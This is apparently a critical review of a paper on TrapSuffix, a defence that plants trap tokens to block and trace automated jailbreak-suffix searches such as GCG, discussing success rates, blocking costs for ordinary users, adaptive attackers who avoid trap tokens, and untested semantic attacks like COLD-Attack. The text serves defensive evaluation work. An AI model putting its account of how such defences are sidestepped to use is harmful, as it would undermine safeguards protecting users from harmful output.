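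The reported average success rate against TrapSuffix is 0.01, which means 1% because the other entries in the table are proportions. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives it as below 0.01%. The 1% leaves out successful attacks whose suffix contained a trap token. With those included, 124 of the 1,500 attempts (about 8%) got a harmful reply, and 109 of the 124 were traceable. The 8% rate is still a large improvement on 53%.

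A provider could stop the 109 traceable attacks by blocking every prompt that contains a trap token. But the calibration Du and colleagues describe guarantees only that at least 80% of ordinary prompts contain no trap tokens, so blocking could affect many ordinary users. The success rate alone doesn't show how many.

The defence was tested against attackers who knew about it, but only with GCG on one model, Qwen-2.5-7B. In one test, the attacker avoided some or all of the trap tokens, and none of the attacks on 25 requests succeeded. Longer searches also failed. But even with no defence, GCG had succeeded on only 16% of a set of 25 requests, so a stronger attack would have made the test more demanding.

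All five attacks in the main comparison add text found by an automated search, but none is a controllable generation method like COLD-Attack or the token-by-token version of AutoDAN. Du and colleagues designed TrapSuffix for searches over suffixes and say that attacks working purely through a prompt's meaning are outside its scope. COLD-Attack's paraphrases, which have no suffix, would be a useful next test.
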